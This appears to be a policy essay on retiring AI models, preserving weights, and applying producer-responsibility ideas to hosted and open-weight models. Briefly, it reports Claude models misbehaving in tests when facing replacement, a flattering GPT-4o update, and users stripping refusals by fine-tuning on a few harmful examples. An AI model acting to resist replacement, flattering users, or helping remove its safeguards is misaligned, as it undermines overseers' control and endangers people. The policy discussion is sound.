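The work involved varies widely. The median application that only sent prompts to a model needed six new lines of code, while the median one built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because the fine-tuning is lost when the base model is retired. Developers can also lose work that isn't code. In *Gpt-image-1 deprecation may break the visual identity of my game project*, the developer of an online card game describes refining a style for its monsters with an image model that OpenAI then scheduled for shutdown.

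When a developer retires a model, scientists lose the ability to repeat experiments that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The 42% figure must now be too low, because the study treated GPT-4o, its second most common model, as having no retirement date.

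### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Researchers could repeat such experiments if the developer kept the weights and ran them again on request. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep a report on the model's deployment.

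Anthropic gave four reasons: the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research, the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and safety. In its safety tests, some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company did not promise to act on the preferences models express in the interviews.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to software developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that later models may not get the same treatment, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the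 original commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o did not mention what would happen to the weights. A user later asked the company about this in a post on its forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*.

Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. In an older version of its *Model Deprecations*, from around September 2024, it promised at least six months for most models. It now promises 60 days, though it also gives most active models a date before which it will not retire them, usually a year after release.

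| Model and service | Notice given | End of service | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| Last GPT-4o versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI has since allowed more time in ChatGPT than it did for GPT-4o. Its *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

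### Australia's rules for government agencies

The Australian government's technical standard for AI makes the agency that uses a system responsible for decommissioning it. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40*, the agency must plan the shutdown, analyse how it will affect operations and the people involved, look for ways to keep the service going, and tell people in advance. *Statement 41* requires the agency to keep compliance records for future audits and to wipe or repurpose the computers. A later addendum on AI agents also requires it to remove each agent's data and memory.

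This makes sense for what the agency controls. A benefits office knows which of its decisions relied on the system and which records an appeal might need, and the model's developer knows neither. But if the office built its system on a hosted model, it can't keep that model running or store a copy. It can plan for the model's retirement but has no say in the timing. Waste plant operators were in a similar position before EPR.

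### Language models as waste

Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026), in *Wasted large language models*, take the comparison with waste literally. EU law defines waste as a substance or object that its holder discards, intends to discard or is required to discard. They replace "substance or object" with "product", so a language model becomes waste when it is discarded and no longer used. They are concerned about the energy used to train it.

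They then apply the EU's waste hierarchy, which ranks five measures from best to worst. Prevention and preparing for re-use mean using existing models for longer, for example by connecting an old model to a database of current facts. Recycling and recovery mean adapting a model that would otherwise go unused, by fine-tuning it, merging it with another or shrinking it to run on smaller machines. Disposal means deleting a model to save storage.

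Husom and colleagues concede several limits. Nobody can be sure that a model is waste, since a copy may be running somewhere. Much fine-tuning uses models that nobody was about to discard, which makes it re-use rather than recycling. New training is often necessary to fix bias or false statements. They also doubt that a growth-based economy will reward keeping old models, and do not expect their framework to become law soon. They do not propose producer responsibility, so their framework would not make developers pay for wasted models or take them back.

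They also leave out the energy used to run the models, which could reverse the conclusion. Suppose training a replacement takes 20 gigawatt-hours, and the new model uses 0.6 watt-hours per answer where the old one used 1. After 50 billion answers, the replacement would have saved as much energy as training it used. Only a popular model could pass that point.

The case for deletion seems weak. Husom and colleagues expect substantial savings from deleting unused models, which they say can each take up several hundred gigabytes. But a 20-terabyte hard disk draws less than ten watts, so storing a 500-gigabyte model on one uses about 2 kilowatt-hours a year. Deleting thousands of forgotten copies might be worthwhile, but deleting the last copy would save almost nothing and leave nobody able to run the model again.

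### Who bears the cost of a retirement

Take-back adds little here, because a developer can delete a hosted model at almost no cost and deletion leaves nothing behind. The burdens of retirement are lost service, broken products and lost records, and they fall mostly on people other than the developer. None of the companies or researchers above compares this with EPR, but EPR addresses a similar incentive problem.

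Suppose 20,000 small businesses depend on a model, and four more months' notice would save each of them $300 in emergency repairs and lost sales, or $6 million in total. Running the model for those months would lose the developer $2 million. The extra notice would save more than it cost, but the savings would go to the customers and the developer would bear the loss. The developer also runs little risk of losing customers if it refuses, because Kim found that only 8% of applications moved to another company's model after a retirement, and that applications that had broken were no more likely to move. A legal minimum of six months' notice, or a charge for shorter notice, would give the developer a reason to wait.

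A good objection to this is that these businesses chose their supplier and could ask for better terms, whereas taxpayers never agreed to deal with anyone's shampoo bottles. OpenAI already offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A large bank can probably negotiate that and a hobbyist can't, but a legal minimum would make everyone pay for notice that many customers don't need.

The objection is much weaker for people who have no contract with the developer. The injured patients in the earlier example of the clinics might need an expert to run the model again to show that it recommended dangerous doses. If the developer has deleted it, test results and old logs may be the only evidence left. Preservation matters more than notice for these people, and it costs much less than keeping a model in public service.

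Anthropic's promise would help them for as long as Anthropic exists. EU electronics law requires a financial guarantee in advance, so it doesn't rely on the producer surviving. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to deposit a copy of the weights with an independent archive, along with money to run the model when a court or researcher has good reason to ask. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a proposal for "evidentiary model escrow", which sounds much like this. However, such an archive would attract thieves, and the weights of a model that can break into company networks may still be safest with the developer.

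## Whether the model fits openly released AI models

Users of an open-weight model don't need a notice period or an archive, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights and run it for as long as they like. A retirement like GPT-4o's wouldn't end their access. But the developer also can't recall those copies, which is the main reason to doubt that EPR has much to offer here.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

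OpenAI could roll back its overly flattering GPT-4o update for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to install it.

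The developer also cannot see how people use the model. A company that hosts its model can notice a customer asking for malware and close the account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

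Safeguards don't last either. Users can switch off filters that run alongside the model. They can also undo its trained refusals by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, which they can use the model itself to generate. One skilled person can then share the altered version with people who don't know how to make it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models now exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

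A fee would be hard to calculate for openly released models. A producer can be charged a fee for each refrigerator it sells, but most developers of open-weight models give the weights away. Download counts are a poor substitute for sales. One company may download a model once and serve ten million customers with it, while a student's test script may download the same file 500 times.

Finally, a refrigerator usually comes back much as it left the factory, whereas an open-weight model that causes harm may have been modified several times by people in different countries who have never dealt with the original developer.

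### Attempts at withdrawal

The company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION, the index of online images used to train it, contained links to child sexual abuse material. The Observatory also identified the model as the most popular one for generating explicit images. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the model for download, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*.

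Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, although a Berkeley researcher had asked days earlier why the model was still there. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), by campaigners who had pressed for the model's removal, reports that people had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month. The campaigners found the model still available on another platform, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told them it would act only on evidence of misuse.

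The model was soon back on Hugging Face too. Hugging Face lists a community copy, last updated on 7 September 2024, with a figure of 2.36 million, apparently its monthly downloads. Another user's copy carries Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which describes the copy as a mirror of Runway's deleted page with no connection to Runway.

This was a weak test of withdrawal, because nobody seems to have tried very hard to remove the copies. It shows that a company achieves little by deleting only its own page. The big platforms might have achieved more if they had all refused to host the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Requiring platforms to remove models would therefore partly substitute for take-back, but it would put the duty on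 them instead of the developer.

Withdrawn datasets have kept circulating in much the same way. Duke University's DukeMTMC, which contains surveillance footage of people on its campus, was withdrawn on 2 June 2019, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes copies and derivatives as still freely available. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, the same month. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a finding that published papers used these two datasets and a third withdrawn one hundreds of times in the months after their retraction. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London still offered.

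Most of these researchers presumably meant no harm, and some may not have known about the problem. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the people responsible gave no reason in three of six high-profile withdrawals, and recommends leaving a clear notice where the dataset used to be. LAION went further by withdrawing its index, deleting more than 2,000 suspect links and publishing a clean version eight months later, which gave honest users a replacement. The models that developers had already trained on the old index did not change.

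### Charging for what nobody can return

EPR already covers some products that nobody can return. A tobacco company can't collect the filters that smokers drop in the street, or know who dropped them. Under the EU's Single-Use Plastics Directive of 2019, producers of filtered cigarettes, drinks cups, food wrappers, wet wipes and several other items must still cover the necessary costs that public authorities incur in clearing up the resulting litter. Germany does this through a national fund, with an initial rate of €8.972 per kilogram of cigarette filters. A filter weighs roughly 0.2 grams, so that comes to about 3.6 cents for a packet of twenty.

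The EU's revised Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive of 2024 applies the same idea to medicines and cosmetics, whose residues end up in the sewers. Large treatment plants must add a stage to remove these residues, in steps up to 2045, and the producers must pay at least 80% of the cost of building and running it. Their contributions depend on how much they sell and how hazardous the residues are, which is a form of fee modulation. Producers are exempt if they sell less than a tonne of the substances a year in the EU, or if the substances break down quickly in wastewater.

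In March 2025 Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul this charge, and drug and cosmetics companies brought their own cases before the EU's General Court. The industries argue that other sectors release similar pollutants without paying, and that the Commission badly underestimated the cost.

As with litter and sewage, a producer of open-weight models can pay for a problem without being able to retrieve its products or watch how people use them. This answers part of the case against EPR, though neither Tse and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues make the comparison.

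The calculation used for cigarette filters is hard to apply to open-weight models. German officials set the rate for filters by dividing the cost of clearing them up by the weight sold. They know which companies sell cigarettes in Germany, the companies report their sales, and littered filters are easy to recognise. An open-weight model may have no sales to report, and its developer may be in a country where the regulator has no power, as can happen with a foreign web shop that ships hairdryers to Lyon. Officials can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, and there is usually no clean-up service whose budget they could look up.

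Abuse imagery may be an exception. Hotlines that handle reports of it have staff and budgets. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. According to IEEE Spectrum, one British hotline examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users had posted on a single forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. A government could estimate the cost of this work, but it would then have to decide whom to charge. Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI paid for the computing power but denies having released or maintained that version, and hobbyists built many of the variants.

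### Who is the producer of a modified model

The EU's AI Act requires less of developers who release their models openly. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or the usual information for downstream developers if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

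Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model on ten million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

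Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer than ten million tokens of training data, which is too little for the person who does it to take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. The original developer has no duty to look for such versions either, because its model falls below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The threshold for people who modify models may be a reasonable way to identify those who have made a model much more capable, but it works poorly for those who have made one less safe, since that takes so little training.

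Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways to deal with modified models. One is for governments to regulate the people who modify them, which would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous version. But at least thousands of people modify models, many of them have few resources, and some don't know enough about the original model to recognise the risks they create.

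Alternatively, governments could require the original developer to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. The remaining option is to rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law instead of new regulation, which may do too little to prevent harm.

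One proposal is to start with guidance for everyone and add duties for original developers, who would have to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. If modified models still caused enough harm, governments could regulate a small group of downstream developers, including anyone who knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards of a regulated model, however little computing power it took. These downstream developers would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

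That would catch the person in the example above if the original model was regulated and someone could identify them. A company selling a modified model would probably register, but an anonymous hobbyist who publishes an "uncensored" version probably wouldn't. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by leaving the original developer liable for changes it should have foreseen.

### Whether openness excuses the developer

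Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer controls training, testing and release. Hosting platforms control what they display about a model's origin and which files they check, while companies that build products control what the model can access and when a person must approve its actions. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence and a bar can be liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

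Lindhqvist also started from control, but his approach holds producers responsible even when they have taken care. A tobacco company, for example, pays for litter however clearly it asks smokers to use a bin. On Buytaert's view, by contrast, a developer that tested its model properly and released it for good reasons is presumably not responsible when a criminal misuses it.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that a developer who gives its model away still has to take due care, even though the release may be generous and very useful to society. He traces the opposing assumption, that open release frees the developer from liability, to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits.

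US product liability law almost certainly doesn't apply to a developer that publishes weights with no commercial motive, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, and the EU's revised rules have a similar exclusion. Negligence law does apply, unless a court makes an exception. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads a model that its developer failed to test properly, and the model induces the teenager to self-harm. The family could sue for negligence even though the developer didn't sell the model.

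Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can give developers an incentive to choose the more harmful way of releasing a model. A hosted model leaves logs that can help victims prove which model an attacker used, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such logs. For example, if a hosted release would cause $10 million of harm and victims could prove half of it, the developer would expect to pay $5 million. If an open release would cause $30 million of harm and victims could prove a tenth of it, the developer would expect to pay $3 million.

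Negligence law can reverse this. A developer that hosts its model with reasonable care pays nothing, while one that a court would find careless for publishing the weights expects to pay $3 million. This works only if courts will call an open release careless. They would have to weigh the extra harm against benefits that a hosted model can't provide, such as letting a hospital run the model without sending patient records to another company.

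### The competition objection

Buytaert warns that rules which only the largest AI companies can satisfy would protect those companies from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. Customers would then depend on a few providers whose systems they can't inspect. Williams and colleagues share some of this concern. They argue that strict duties on original developers might lead them to forbid modifications, and that duties on downstream developers would burden start-ups most.

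Developers who give their models away would find it harder to recover a fee on each new model. If the fee were $2 million, a company with 20 million paying customers could recover it by charging each of them 10 cents. A university that releases its model for free has no customers to charge, and might decide not to publish it.

One possible solution is an exemption like the wastewater directive's for small quantities. Tse and colleagues similarly limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier, and most of the organisations that release these, including Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, are not small. However, an exemption for less capable models would also cover models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is far from today's frontier but has still caused serious harm. A better rule might exempt small developers from fees but not from basic duties, such as checking training data for abuse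 material.

### What a developer can still owe

Of Lindhqvist's four kinds of responsibility, informative responsibility best fits openly released models. A developer can publish its test results, warn users about dangerous modifications, number its versions clearly and give people a way to report problems, all without controlling the copies. It's therefore a little odd that the AI Act relaxes documentation duties for open models, although developers must publish some of the same information to qualify for the exemption.

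Liability still applies in law but loses much of its effect when victims can't show which model harmed them. Physical responsibility mostly disappears, because the developer can do little more than delete its own page, ask platforms to remove copies and offer a corrected version. Economic responsibility could survive if the developer paid at release, when it still has full control and its identity is clear. If governments announced the charge in advance, it would also avoid the objection in the Vysočina Wind case.

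Duties at release could also improve the design of the AI model, which is what Lindhqvist wanted from EPR. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes before publishing them, to see what a well-resourced criminal could achieve. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving access first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group of users, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

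The most durable safeguard may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information.

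A release charge could reward such work by being lower for models that resist tampering. The amount would be hard to set, because a model's future costs are probably even harder to predict than a refrigerator's. Ramakrishnan notes that people may discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

Developers could also argue that their model adds little risk because similar ones are already available. Tse and colleagues warn that the risks accumulate even if each developer is right. If ten releases in a row each raised the number of successful cyberattacks by 2%, the total would rise by about 22%.

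It may be easier to charge developers for defences than for harm. Under the wastewater directive, producers pay towards a treatment stage with a known cost, and nobody has to trace a polluted river to a particular pill. Tse and colleagues list defences that would limit the damage from AI, including stronger cybersecurity and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These programmes have budgets, and a government could recover part of the money from developers when they release highly capable models. Hosted models create some of the same risks, so their developers would have to contribute too. The government would still need a fair way to divide the bill, and it has no sales figures or reliable usage figures for open models.
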